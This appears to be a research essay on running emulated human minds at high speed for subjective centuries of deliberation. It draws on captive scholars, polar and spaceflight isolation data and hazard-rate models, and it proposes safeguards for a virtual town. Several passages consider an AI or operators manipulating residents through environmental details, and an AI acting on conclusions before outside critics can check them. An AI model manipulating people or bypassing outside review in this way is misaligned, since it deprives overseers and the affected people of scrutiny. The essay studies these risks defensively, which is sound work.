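Captivity caused faults in both men's mathematics, because one worked in haste and the other lacked access to the literature. But outsiders could find and repair those faults without knowing either man's state of mind, just as they could check the proofs from Armstrong's isolated copies.

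Checking a proof can show that it is correct, but not that it was worth finding. Friedman describes the Italian geometer Oscar Chisini and his students, who worked from the 1930s to the 1950s with little contact with the new algebraic methods that were transforming their field. The Fascist regime cut Italian mathematicians off from colleagues abroad, but Chisini's group also chose not to follow the new work. Chisini distrusted algebra, preferred string models, and ignored an algebraic theory of braids that was directly relevant to his research. Friedman calls such research "minor", meaning other mathematicians saw it, then or later, as marginal or outdated. It is debatable whether this was poor judgement or a legitimate difference in taste, and a referee could have checked the proofs without deciding.

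Historical work is only partly checkable. Braudel said that "without my captivity I would surely have written a completely different book". His history plays down battles and treaties in favour of slow changes in geography, trade and society. Parker (2025), in *The Transformations of Fernand Braudel*, connects this outlook with his years as a prisoner. Some commentators see the outlook as a flight from the present, but *Fernand Braudel, prisonnier en Allemagne* objects that Braudel's camp lectures dealt with the present at least as much as with the sixteenth century.

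Other historians can check Braudel's facts against the archives, but they have no such check on his view that events matter little. A prisoner who hears mostly bad news has a motive to believe that news is superficial, though he may be right. Captivity could therefore have changed Braudel's sense of what was important without introducing any factual errors.

Moral and political conclusions are even harder to check. Gramsci's readers have argued for decades about his theory of how ruling classes win consent, and his fame doesn't prove he was right. If illness and a shortage of good opponents distorted his thinking, only long argument among people outside his cell could reveal it. An AI that acted on the conclusions of emulated deliberators as soon as they finished would leave no time for such argument.

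The French officers' camps are also a case where isolation from critics may have harmed political judgement, though this is contested. Friedman cites a historian's finding that support for Marshal Pétain, who led the Vichy regime that collaborated with Germany, swept the camps between autumn 1940 and summer 1942. The regime aimed propaganda at the officers. In Leray's camp, the prisoners named their stadium after Pétain, and the camp newspaper was not allowed to comment on politics. The philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who was in another camp, said long afterwards that parts of Pétain's programme had attracted him until 1941, and that the propaganda had been massive.

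Captivity may not have caused the officers' enthusiasm for Pétain. Many people in France, who had far more freedom to talk, also supported him in those years, and the historian Friedman cites attributes some of the officers' enthusiasm to their military service. The enthusiasm also didn't last in Leray's camp, where an underground resistance group eventually became the dominant force. To show that captivity mattered, someone would have to compare the prisoners with similar officers who had gone home.

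Historians disagree about Leray's own conduct too, even after eighty years, although any competent topologist can check his theorems. Sigmund and colleagues write that collaboration was never an issue for him. But Christophe Eckes (2020) reconsiders his career in the camp in *Captivité et consécration scientifique*, and Friedman reports that Eckes sees "silent cooperation" with the Germans where others have seen quiet resistance.

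## Extrapolating from months to subjective centuries

Jean Leray's five years in a prison camp were long by the standards of isolation research. Most studies of polar crews and simulated missions last less than 18 months, while the proposals for emulated people involve deliberating for centuries or ten thousand years. *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*, a study set in Antarctica, puts even a trip to Mars at 500 days or more, well beyond the time anyone has spent in a spacecraft. To say anything about year 50, we have to rely on poorly measured records of longer isolation or on an assumption about how risk changes with time.

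### The longest records

| Kind of record | Longest well-known case | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Valeri Polyakov, 437 days on Mir, 1994–95 | How one trained man's mood and performance changed over 14 months | One person |
| Simulated mission | Mars-500, 520 days | The same for six men, without weightlessness or danger | They could leave |
| Repeated polar winters | More than ten winters at the South Pole, for a few people | Whether someone who coped once can cope again | They go home between winters |
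| Solitary confinement | Albert Woodfox, about 43 years in Louisiana | That a person can still reason well after decades mostly alone | Nobody knows how typical he was |
| Enclosed religious life | Teresita Barajuen, 86 years in a Spanish convent | That a small group with a fixed routine can suit someone for a lifetime | Unhappy novices leave, and new members join |
| Remote island | Tristan da Cunha, settled since 1816 | How a small community's customs last over generations | Children are born and ships call |

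Polyakov's is the best-measured record of its length. Psychologists tested him before, during and after the flight. His mood and performance on a tracking task got worse in his first three weeks in orbit and his first two weeks back on Earth, but held steady for the year or so in between. This is evidence against steady decline, at least in a doctor who had already spent eight months in space.

People who winter repeatedly have far more time on the ice than Polyakov had in orbit, but they chose to go back. According to USC Dworak-Peck, an American school of social work, many people feel a strong sense of accomplishment after a polar stay and volunteer to return. Those who hated their first winter mostly don't return. Ten winters separated by summers at home also differ from ten years of continuous isolation.

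For nearly all of the period from 1972 to 2016, Woodfox spent about 23 hours a day in a cell. He had attacks of claustrophobia, but he also studied law, taught another prisoner to read and published a lucid memoir after his release. He could talk to men in nearby cells, so he wasn't completely alone. His case shows that decades in solitary don't always destroy a person's reason, but it doesn't show how often they do, because prisoners who lost their reason rarely publish memoirs.

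Barajuen entered her convent at 19 and almost never left before she died at 105. Hers is the only individual record that comes close to a subjective century, though it is less than a hundredth of ten thousand years. Nobody measured her mood or judgement.

Island communities have lasted longer still. When a volcano erupted on Tristan da Cunha in 1961, British officials moved the whole population of fewer than 300 people to England. After more than a year there, the islanders voted overwhelmingly to go home. This is better evidence of contentment than a prisoner's or a nun's wish to stay, because the islanders had tried the alternative. On Pitcairn, an even smaller island in the Pacific, a court convicted six men in 2004 of sexual offences against girls, and some of the island's women defended early sex as a local custom. A closed community can evidently be stable and still accept things that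 most outsiders would find appalling.

### Four models with the same first year

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harm begins in someone who has not yet suffered it. Estimates for polar crews usually start from *Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica* (Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues, 2004). The commonly used figure is that about 5 percent of people who winter in Antarctica develop a psychiatric disorder, and *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms* (Fukunishi, Ono and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 5.2 percent. Of these cases, 30 percent were mood disorders, 28 percent were adjustment disorders (unusually severe reactions to a change in circumstances) and 21 percent were sleep disorders. The rest were personality and substance disorders.

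This is roughly 5 percent a year, though the real figure could be higher or lower. If the cases arose over nine months, the yearly rate would be nearly 7 percent. But some of these people would have become ill at home, so the rate due to isolation could be lower. Palinkas writes that the winterers' rate is no higher than the American population's, and *A psychiatric formulary for long-duration spaceflight* (Friedman and Bui, 2017) puts it below the population's. However, doctors had screened the winterers beforehand, so they should have been healthier than average.

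The simplest assumption is that everybody faces the same hazard $h$ every year. The share of people still unaffected after $t$ years is then

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

With $h = 0.05$, half of the group would have been ill at least once within 14 years, and after 100 years only 0.6 percent would never have been ill. Even if the designers of a virtual environment could prevent every sleep and substance disorder, the annual rate would fall only to about 3.6 percent, and 2.6 percent of the group would get through a century unaffected.

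Now suppose instead that a tenth of people carry a 50 percent risk each year and the rest carry none:

$$S(t) = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5^t$$

The first-year figure is again 5 percent, but 90 percent of people remain unaffected after a century, or after any length of time.

People might instead adapt, so that each person's risk halves every year. Or isolation might wear them down, so that the risk rises by one percentage point a year.

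| Model | Rate in year 1 | Rate in year 2 among those still unaffected | Unaffected after 10 years | Unaffected after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5% | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Unequal risk | 5% | 2.6% | 90% | 90% |
| Adaptation | 5% | 2.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Wear | 5% | 6% | 37% | Almost none |

A single year of data isn't enough to distinguish between these four models, because they all fit it exactly. Observing more people for a year doesn't help. A thousand people observed for one year and ten people observed for a century both provide 1,000 person-years, but the two are interchangeable only if the risk stays constant over time, which is the assumption in doubt.

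Following people for a second year would help a little. To distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 2.6 percent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would have to follow about 560 people who had come through the first year unaffected and stayed on without a break. That is nearly three times the winter population of McMurdo. Even that study wouldn't separate unequal risk from adaptation, because the two explanations predict almost identical rates in both the second and third years.

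The last two possibilities would call for different precautions. If risk is unequal, a trial run of five subjective years would reveal 31 out of every 32 vulnerable people, and the designers could go ahead with the others. If people adapt, the early years are dangerous for everyone, and anyone who gets through them is safest if left running. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how values could be made to last for millions of years, suggests starting a reset copy of a mind whenever an institution faces a difficult decision, since that copy has had no chance to drift. Resetting people would be an excellent precaution against wear, but if people adapt, it would return them to their riskiest year every time.

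### Evidence on the shape of the risk

NASA's *Evidence Report* on behavioural risks says it is unknown whether the effects of long flights grow in proportion to their length, accelerate or level off. It cites research supporting several patterns, including early problems that level off and early problems that return near the end. NASA's risk board puts the likelihood of adverse changes in its top category, above 10 percent per person per year, for both a one-year flight in Earth orbit and a Mars mission of up to 1,224 days. The board expects worse consequences on the Mars mission, but because the top category has no upper limit, the ratings can't show whether the yearly likelihood rises with mission length.

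The same report says that no psychiatric disorder has been reported on the Space Shuttle or the International Space Station, but this is limited evidence of a low rate. Its source for the station dates from 2018, by which time crews had spent very roughly 70 person-years on board. If the true rate were 4 percent a year, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of no cases in that time. Astronauts also have a reason not to report symptoms, because a diagnosis could stop them from flying again.

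There is some evidence that some people are at greater risk than others. Fukunishi and colleagues gave questionnaires to members of a Japanese expedition before departure and every three months in Antarctica. They excluded 16 people who already had at least mild symptoms of depression. Of the 68 they analysed, 25 reached the threshold for mild depression at least once during the stay, and eight reached a more serious level. The people who did so had started with slightly more symptoms and were more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry and irritability. Within the range the researchers considered healthy, each extra point on the depression scale before departure multiplied the odds by about 1.9.

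That fits the very different reactions of the six Mars-500 men, but not a sharp division between a vulnerable tenth and a safe majority. The scores of the two Japanese groups overlapped considerably. Palinkas found few traits that predicted how Americans would fare over the winter, and he thinks conditions at the station matter more than stable differences between people. In his study of 119 people who wintered in 1989, the only independent predictor of late-winter depression was how depressed someone had been before leaving. So risk may vary from person to person, and designers may not be able to tell in advance who is at risk.

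The Japanese result also shows how much depends on what counts as a case. Twenty-five out of 68 is 37 percent, and at a constant rate of 37 percent a year, only 1 percent of people would remain unaffected after ten years.

People outside isolation also become mentally ill, and their illness can be studied over longer periods. Mood disorders made up 30 percent of the Antarctic cases and affected about 1.6 percent of winterers. If everyone faced that risk every year, about 55 percent would have had a mood disorder after 50 years. Fukunishi and colleagues put the lifetime rate of depression at only 15 to 18 percent, which suggests that some people become ill repeatedly while others never do. But surveys miss episodes that people have forgotten. In Dunedin, New Zealand, researchers have assessed about 1,000 people repeatedly since childhood. By age 45, 86 percent had met the criteria for some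 mental disorder at least once. Over the 34 years from age 11, that is equivalent to a constant risk of about 5.6 percent a year, which is close to the Antarctic rate for all disorders.

One result covers depression and the other covers every kind of disorder, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the Dunedin result suggests that counting the people who have ever been ill isn't very informative. By middle age, most people have been ill at some point, and most of them still hold jobs and form sensible opinions.

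### Illness that ends and illness that doesn't

For a deliberation, it is more useful to know how many people are ill at any one time. If healthy people become ill at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and an episode lasts $d$ years on average, the long-run share of people who are ill is

$$p = \frac{\lambda d}{1 + \lambda d}$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$ and episodes of half a year, each person would be ill 2.4 percent of the time. Over a century, each would have about five episodes on average and spend about two and a half years ill. About half the time, nobody in a town of 30 would be ill. So although the constant-risk model leaves only 0.6 percent of people untouched over a century, it is compatible with a group in which nearly everyone is healthy at any given time.

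Unequal risk gives almost the same average, 2.6 percent, but three people in the town of 30 would each be ill about a quarter of the time, and the other 27 never would. The others might learn to discount what those three said even when the three were well, which would be unfair to the three and bad for the deliberation.

Both calculations assume that everybody recovers. If one episode in 20 never ended and the risk stayed constant, about 22 percent of the group would be permanently ill after a century, 91 percent after a thousand years, and practically everyone after ten thousand. No existing study could detect such a low rate of permanent illness. The same arithmetic applies to anything that happens rarely and can't be undone, such as a lasting split in the group or a change in values that people come to approve of. At 1 percent a year, an irreversible split has a 63 percent chance of happening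 within a century.

The evidence on recovery is fairly good, but it comes from people who went home. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas 1986) examined 327 enlisted Navy men who had wintered between 1963 and 1974. In the 12 months after their return, their rate of hospital admission, a crude measure of recovery, did not differ significantly from that of a control group. In a later summary, Palinkas reports that winterers went on to have fewer admissions than other people, and he takes this as a sign that the experience can be good for those who seek it out.

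### Isolation caused by speed

At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a reply that takes one hour outside arrives after about 42 subjective days, and a sentence that a friend outside reads aloud in ten seconds lasts nearly three hours. Over a subjective century, the deliberators would receive 36 issues of a daily newspaper. A better connection would not shorten these delays, because they come from how fast biological people think and talk.

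The people outside, by contrast, would have too much to read. At a 1,000-fold speedup, thirty deliberators who each wrote 1,000 words per subjective day would produce 30 million words per outside day. About 250 people would have to read eight hours a day to keep up. Outsiders would have to rely on samples or summaries, so they could easily miss the week when something went wrong.

Fast emulated people could also lose touch with one another. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calculates that emulations, or "ems", running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within 15 kilometres. They react in about a ten-thousandth of a second, the time light takes to travel 15 kilometres and back. By the same reasoning, people running at 100,000 times human speed would have to be within about 150 metres. The deliberators' computers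 would need to share a site, which would expose them all to the same fire or power cut.

However, speed only separates people who run at different speeds. Most of Hanson's ems live in crowded cities where others run about as fast as they do, so they are no more isolated than people in Tokyo. A deliberating group would be isolated because it was small as well as fast. Running a whole city at high speed would avoid this isolation if there were enough computing power and willing people.

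The group could also slow down to talk to outsiders. At a speedup of 1,000, a subjective year takes just under nine hours. If the deliberators ran at normal speed for one hour each subjective year, they could talk with family or critics in real time, and the century would take about 41 days of outside time instead of 36.5. That delay seems small unless the deadline is very close. But one hour a year is still very little company, and the visitors would have aged only about nine hours since the last visit.

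### What no human has experienced

Some features of a very long deliberation have no precedent among existing crews, such as the amount a person would have to remember. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits of information over a lifetime, roughly the contents of a hundred long books with pictures. A brain has more than a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each held a single bit, a brain could store 100,000 lifetimes of memories. This calculation is very crude, because memories share synapses and new learning can interfere with old memories long before the brain is full.

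Forgetting may therefore be a bigger worry than running out of memory capacity. People of 80 have forgotten most of their thirties. A deliberator in year 300 might know the arguments from year 10 only through notes. If the notes record that she dropped an objection, she may not be able to tell whether she had answered it or grown tired of it.

The absence of ageing is harder to assess. People's brains age as they gain experience, so we can't separate the effects of long experience on thinking from those of brain deterioration. If people become set in their ways because their neurons deteriorate, an emulation without that deterioration could avoid the problem. But if the cause is decades of learning that certain ideas work, the emulation would have the same problem for much longer.

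Emulated people would also have no new generation unless the designers arranged one. Convents and island communities have lasted for centuries by replacing their members, and the newcomers don't share all of the old quarrels. Science may also depend on newcomers. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the fields of 452 leading life scientists who had died early. After the deaths, researchers who had never worked with those scientists published more in the same fields, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential. Perhaps they had been unwilling to challenge a leading scientist, or hadn't been able to get their ideas considered.

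*AGI and Lock-in* lists human immortality among the conditions that might stabilise the world's values, because it would reduce the drift that comes with generational change. Similarly, a group would keep more of its original values and mistakes if its members live through the whole deliberation instead of being replaced. Whether this is good depends on how sound the group's values were at the start, and the group is deliberating because nobody is sure of that.

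### Hanson's limit on a useful career

Robin Hanson is one of the few people to estimate how long an emulated mind, or "em", would remain useful. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he estimates that an em could stay useful at work for "perhaps a subjective century" before having to slow down and retire. The summary of his book gives a longer estimate of "a subjective few centuries".

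Hanson reasons that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments. An em that has spent a hundred years learning to do one job well would find it hard to change when the job changed, and younger ems would outcompete it. He expects old ems to retire because others are better at the work, and doesn't expect them to go mad. Once retired, they can live on cheaply at low speed.

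Hanson's limit therefore depends on competition, which a deliberation might not have. A thinker who is slightly less flexible than a younger rival loses the job in Hanson's economy, but could still contribute to a discussion of ethics. Inflexibility would still be a problem, because a deliberator has to be able to abandon a view after defending it for 80 years. A virtual town might also change very little, so its residents could become extremely well adapted to one another and to a fixed set of questions.

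The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has observed a mind with 200 years of experience, so the choice between one century and several is largely guesswork. Hanson also expects ems to become calmer, more trusting and more open as they age, as people do. Openness is different from the ability to relearn a job, but it is the kind of flexibility most needed for discussing values, so his forecast is fairly encouraging on this point.

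If Hanson is right, a subjective century is near the limit for one set of minds. Ten thousand years would take between 30 and 100 successive careers, and each new set of people would have to learn from the last. That would be much more like the history of a university than one person's long deliberation. Hanson doesn't expect most ems to run for long anyway. In his scenario, copies that end or retire within a few hours do most of the work.

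### Wyeth's claim that competent schemes are safe

Cole Wyeth, an AI alignment researcher, is more optimistic in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He argues that emulating yourself and running the copy faster may be the only sure way to build an intelligence greater than yours that shares your aims. He accepts that someone could ruin this by running the copy 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane, but he thinks that "basically competent schemes do not have this problem". He says he has never seen a solid argument to the contrary, so he won't defend the position further for now.

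This puts the burden of proof on the critics. That would be reasonable if we had long experience of emulations doing well, but nobody has any experience of them. Wei Dai also gave no evidence for the more pessimistic claim that a person thinking alone for a few years would probably go crazy. The two claims are compatible, since Dai was describing one person alone and presumably wouldn't call that a competent scheme.

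Wyeth could cite more evidence than he does. Palinkas (1995) reports that, according to most investigators, polar crews' symptoms are fairly mild and isolated duty doesn't cause psychiatric disorders in otherwise healthy people. Polyakov's 14 months, Barajuen's 86 years and even Woodfox's 43 show that people can stay sane through long confinement. The prevalence calculation also supports his view, because a group whose members recover can stay mostly healthy even if everyone has bad years. Insanity within the first subjective year looks unlikely for a group of screened volunteers with decent conditions.

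The support weakens quickly after that, for the reasons discussed with the hazard models. The claim also depends heavily on what "competent" means. If a competent scheme is one that keeps people sane, the claim is true by definition. Testing it would require specifying the scheme in advance, including the number of people, their contact with outsiders and the speed. Wyeth's own example of a bad scheme, running 10,000 times faster than everything else, is awkward for the proposals here because fitting ten thousand subjective years into one outside year would require that speed. Companions running at the same speed might be enough to make such a plan workable, but his brief remark doesn't cover that case.

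Wyeth is much less confident about values. He expects an emulation's values to drift from those of its original over time unless somebody takes deliberate countermeasures, and he suspects that close agreement between the two would eventually break down under most conditions. He thinks the emulation would usually still care about its original at least a little. That might stop it from harming the original, but it wouldn't be enough to make the emulation's conclusions a good guide to what the original would have endorsed.

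One commenter objected that his values had already changed over the past ten years, and that he could imagine hundreds of years of drift turning him into someone he would find horrifying. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change, and that his own past self would endorse him now. The commenter thought that only about a tenth of this apparent endorsement was real, and that most of it came from people judging the change by their new values.

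Wyeth also argued that minds become much more stable once people grow up. That is true within the range we can observe, and it is the best reason to expect drift to slow down. But even slow change can become large over a thousand years, and the commenter pointed out that adults still change over decades and are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

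## Designing a virtual environment for long deliberation

Nobody can test Wyeth's claim that competent schemes are safe until someone describes a competent scheme. The obvious starting point is what polar stations and space agencies already do to keep crews well, which psychologists call countermeasures. Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues (2023), experts invited by the European Space Agency, list 23 countermeasures in *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration*, from mindfulness training to surprise parcels. They concede that, apart from a few initial studies, hardly anyone has tested what these measures achieve.

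The measures affect who goes, the mix of people, their surroundings, their daily life, their contact with the outside, and the length of the stay. Designers of a virtual environment could change all six, though some changes would take far fewer resources than others.

### What has helped crews

Choosing and training people are the most common measures before a mission. *Long-term spaceflight composite stress induces depression and cognitive impairment in astronauts*, a 2023 review, recommends combining performance tests, questionnaires, life histories, interviews and observation, and excluding people with a history of mental illness. It also suggests that teams may work better if their members are calm, agreeable, conscientious, open and outgoing. These recommendations are mostly informed opinion. Most of the submariners Satloff counted had passed their screening, and Pagnini and colleagues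 say that existing data on individual differences are of limited use for predicting how people will cope. Some of the advice could be wrong for a deliberation, because agreeable people may drop a sound objection to avoid conflict.

Previous experience may be a better guide. *Physiological evidence of stress reduction during a summer Antarctic expedition* (2024) reports that it significantly influenced how stress changed during the expedition. Designers could give every candidate some experience through a trial run.

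The best-tested kind of training is rehearsal for emergencies. In *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, Sharp, Kelson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies of virtual reality for people in space or isolation, but found no studies of AI companions that met their criteria. Six of the 19 put volunteers through a simulated fire on the space station. In the largest of these, with 65 volunteers, those whose training stress rose gradually or adapted to their reactions reported less anxiety than those who practised only the skills. Residents of a virtual town could rehearse a bitter dispute about the group's purpose, starting with a mild version, though it's a guess that this would help.

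The three South Pole crews still provide the most useful evidence on what mix of people to include, since the crew with spare social organisers stayed united. Three crews are too few to settle much, but spare organisers are easy to add. Pagnini and colleagues list how to recognise compatible teams as an open question.

Researchers have repeatedly tested virtual nature, mostly for minutes at a time. Anderson, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Relaxation with immersive natural scenes presented using virtual reality*, gave 18 people a stressful task and then 15 minutes in a virtual scene. Negative mood fell by 1.2 and 1.1 points after two natural scenes and by 0.4 after an indoor one, a small difference on a scale from 10 to 50. People benefited more from the natural scene they preferred. A later study by Anderson and other colleagues, which Sharp and colleagues include, covered 43 people at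 a Canadian military base and in two simulated missions. The participants found the natural scenes more restful, but their mood did not differ significantly between scenes.

In the newest trial, *The scent of serenity*, Abbott, Russell and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 29 sailors on an American warship to a headset showing a garden, forest or beach, to the same headset with matching smells, or to no treatment. Those with headsets had four 15-minute sessions over two weeks. The sailors who also got the smells reported less negative mood straight after the sessions than at the start of the study ($p = 0.02$). Neither headset group showed a lasting benefit for mood, stress or thinking.

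Even the short-lived benefit is uncertain, because the control group never rated their mood after a comparable break. Fifteen quiet minutes away from work might have helped as much. Only 23 sailors finished: ten controls, eight who used the headset with smells and five who used the headset alone. The method of assignment should have put nine or ten in each group, so the headset-only group apparently lost about half its members while the control group lost none. Abbott and colleagues attribute the losses to the demands of running the ship.

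Studies on land have similar gaps. *Improving immersive experiences in virtual natural setting for public health*, a 2024 meta-analysis of trials, mostly with patients, reports that most control groups received ordinary care without a headset, so distraction could explain some of the benefit. *A systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of virtual reality nature effects* (2025), which covers students, found only two studies that compared virtual nature with real nature. In one, virtual and real nature both reduced negative mood, but only real nature increased positive mood. Several of the crews described earlier lost positive feeling without becoming distressed, so virtual nature may not restore what they lost.

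A simulated forest could be as vivid to an emulated person as anything else they perceived, so the gap between virtual and real nature might disappear. But a headset gives a sailor a break from the ship, and emulated people who lived beside the forest would get no such break. Trials of 15 minutes can't show whether a pleasant view still helps after ten years.

The evidence on other surroundings is also thin. In a 2023 study that Sharp and colleagues include, Winn and Jayadas showed 40 people virtual interiors with and without natural elements. People felt calmer and performed better in the interiors with natural elements, but spent less than 15 minutes in each. Pagnini and colleagues still list the effects of plants and architecture on crews as unknown. At Concordia, Cantisani and colleagues found more conflict and suspicion when people spent more time close together, which indirectly supports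 providing private space. The 45-day simulation described earlier is weak evidence for lighting that changes through the day.

Exercise has had mixed effects on mood. In another study from the same review, Keller and colleagues had five men row for 30 minutes, six days a week, for two weeks with a headset and two weeks without. Negative mood increased without the headset, which suggests the scenery it showed relieved some of the boredom. On the French submarine, however, exercise did not prevent the decline in positive emotion.

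Crews seem to need both a routine and some control over it. The Portuguese submariners credited their fixed schedule with making a tedious study easier, while Glass and Singer's volunteers did better when they had a switch, even though they hardly used it. Pagnini and colleagues say researchers have barely studied what happens when a crew largely runs itself on a long mission.

Much of the remaining advice is opinion. *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, a January 2026 review, recommends leisure because it helps people detach from work, and suggests letting them bring personal belongings. *Paving the way to better understand the effects of prolonged spaceflight*, a 2023 review, recommends meaningful work, learning, and growing plants. It also argues that each person needs a different mix of measures, which should change during the stay. This is plausible, since the six Mars-500 crew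 members reacted very differently.

Family contact has slightly better support. On the HI-SEAS missions in Hawaii, a 20-minute delay ruled out conversation, so crew members used a virtual world to exchange recordings with family and friends, in 45-minute sessions three times a week. Six people who used it felt closer to their families than a comparison group did, and people who were more involved with family and friends reported less stress. But four of the papers in *Human social isolation and stress*, a 2024 systematic review, come from these missions, so they should be counted as roughly one small study. The review also shows that studies often don't report what contact people had with their families or whether they could leave early, which makes it hard to learn about either from the older literature.

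The experience of crews offers little guidance on how long a stay should be, because planners usually set the length by the weather or the mission's tasks, with little regard for how long the crew could comfortably bear it.

### What would become cheap

The designers of a virtual environment could easily provide most of what a station manager struggles to supply. Once they had built one good house, they could copy it for everyone and add a garden. They could also give people a proper sunrise, fresh fruit all winter and a different coastline every month. Nothing would have to be shipped in, although a richer simulation would use more computing power.

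Contact at equal speed would remain expensive, because the designers would have to slow the residents down or emulate their friends as well.

Residents would also need to trust the operators, and spending more money wouldn't easily secure that trust. Unlike a polar crew, which can inspect its own generator, emulated people could inspect the machine that runs them only through tools that somebody else controls. A real exit would also depend on outsiders, and it would be expensive, because anyone who left would need somewhere to live and somebody outside would have to keep paying for the computing.

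### A town of two hundred

The commenter under Armstrong's post suggested asking an AI to make a virtual copy of a pleasant town, where food would appear in the shops and water in the pipes without maintenance. Only the research team would live there, at least 30 people and ideally a few hundred, with plenty of friends and family. The commenter meant it to run for about five years, and agreed that such plans become dangerous when people think for a long time compared with current lifespans.

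A century would therefore go well beyond what the commenter had in mind. Suppose that designers attempt it anyway, at a speed-up factor of 1,000, with 30 deliberators and 170 friends and relatives who have other things to do. They might offer terms like these:

| Feature | Terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Reviews after years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, when each resident decides privately whether to continue | Guess; no crew study comes near these lengths |
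| Leave | Four weeks a year elsewhere in the virtual world, at the same speed, with no deliberation | Opinion that leisure aids recovery |
| Contact | One hour a year at normal speed, and a week at each review | Weak evidence that contact helps; the amount is a guess |
| Outside critics | A week of argument at each review, with written replies | Inference from captive scholars and persuasion experiments |
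| Work | An ordinary part-time job for everyone | Indirect evidence from crews with real work |
| Health checks | Monthly, with results going to a doctor outside | Evidence that a crew's own doctor can misjudge its mood |
| Stopping | Pause if four deliberators are ill at once; end the fast run if six are | Arithmetic from uncertain rates |
| Exit | A home in another community, with the computing paid for in advance | Ethical requirement, with some laboratory support |

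The review dates double each time, so the town would never run more than twice as long as the period outsiders had already examined. At each review, residents would spend a week at normal speed with their visitors and critics. The operators would then pause the town for a week while outsiders studied the results. The critics should include people who opposed the project, and the designers shouldn't choose all of them.

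These seven reviews would take 14 weeks of outside time, so the century would need about four and a half months instead of 36.5 days. The commenter's team, with a lead of one week, would lose that lead before finishing even the first review. Designers in a race would be tempted to drop the outside checks and keep the gardens, which take almost no outside time.

Leave is also awkward, because five and a half years would pass in the town while one resident spent a weekend at normal speed. Residents would have to take their ordinary leave at high speed, or the operators would have to slow everyone down together.

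Friends and family would make the town less like a polar crew, but their consent would need special care. A man with no interest in the project may find it hard to refuse if his wife wants to join for a century. Children couldn't consent at all. If the designers left them out and allowed no births, the residents would have to decide the future of children after decades without meeting any.

The commenter's self-maintaining town would also lack the practical work that occupies polar and submarine crews. It might be better to leave residents some repairs to do, such as fixing an occasional leaking pipe. That's a guess, but the designers could test it during the first year by asking half the residents to maintain their own district and comparing how they fared with the other half.

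### Health checks and stopping

Health checks are meant to catch problems while they are still small. *Red risks for a journey to the red planet* quotes NASA's official risk statement, which warns that mental disorders could develop if earlier problems go "undetected and unmitigated". But *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine* describes astronauts as reluctant to have their emotions monitored. It suggests combining their own reports with measures that are harder for them to control, such as facial analysis and heart recordings.

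An emulation would allow much closer monitoring, because operators could in principle read the state of the whole brain. This might reveal depression early, but it would also expose private thoughts about the operators. The designers could limit the automatic checks to a few agreed signs of illness and send the results to an independent doctor. They could also let residents switch the checks off for a while. At Concordia, crew members who deliberately left their sensors off were sometimes also withdrawing from the group, so the doctor should notice if someone's checks stay off.

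Questionnaire scores alone aren't enough to decide when to stop a deliberation. In the crew that Cantisani and colleagues studied, one person scored above 40 on both scales of paranoid thinking, a level that counts as severe. Cantisani and colleagues doubted that anyone so ill could function in such a small, dependent crew, and they repeated their analysis without that person. The score may have been misleading, or a very suspicious person may have kept doing their job through the winter, and a stopping rule based on one score would have treated both cases alike.

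Unlike the operators of a station, the operators of a virtual environment could pause it during a crisis. Nobody inside would experience the gap, and outside doctors could spend a week studying the problem before the next subjective second. At high speed, a subjective day would last less than a minute and a half outside, so these pauses would be necessary and would have to be triggered automatically.

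A rule for pausing can be more sensitive than a rule for ending the run, because the residents lose no subjective time in a false alarm. At the rates used in the earlier recovery calculation (5 percent a year, with episodes of six months), and if the illnesses are independent, four of the 30 deliberators would be ill at once about every 25 years, five about every 150 years, and six about every 1,200. A pause every 25 years is tolerable, so four is a reasonable trigger. Six would be strong evidence that the illnesses shared a cause or weren't ending.

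These numbers depend on rates from Antarctica that may be wrong for emulated people, so the designers should revise them at each review. The rule would also miss a group that had lost its enthusiasm without becoming ill. To detect this, outsiders could track how often deliberators raise new objections and how often they change their minds. If both rates stayed near zero for a year, the operators should pause the town and find out why.

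When the fast run ends, the residents must not be switched off. They could go on living in the town at normal speed while outsiders decide what to do with their unfinished work.

### Problems that the remedies create

Whoever designs the town can influence what its residents conclude. The commenter wanted an AI to fill in thousands of details without using them to manipulate people, and proposed sampling the town at random from the possibilities the AI considered likely. This would make it harder for an AI to choose details for their effect on the residents. But the designers would still have decided what counts as a nice town, and choices such as whether to include churches or a factory suggest different ideas of the good life.

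Designers could also steer residents deliberately. They could arrange fine weather after meetings that went the designers' way, or house two allies at opposite ends of town so that they seldom met. They could do this without altering anyone's brain, and residents might never notice. The earlier test with opposing briefings would also work here. Researchers would run copies of the group in two very different towns and see whether their conclusions varied with the surroundings. The test would miss the influence of anything the towns have in common.

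The power to adjust people's moods could be harmful even if nobody uses it. Suppose a deliberator wakes up convinced by an argument she has resisted for ten years. At home she would assume she had finally understood it, but in the town she might suspect that the operators had changed her overnight, and she could not rule this out from inside. She might then distrust even her best ideas. Pagnini and colleagues list the effect of trust and privacy on astronauts' use of digital support as an open question, so studies of crews offer little evidence about this problem.

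The deterministic design in *The Peerless* could help reassure her. An outside auditor with the starting state and a complete record of everything that entered the town could run it again and compare the results. A secret change to someone's mood would show up as a difference. She would still have to trust the auditor and the record, and the second run would put another copy of everyone through the same years.

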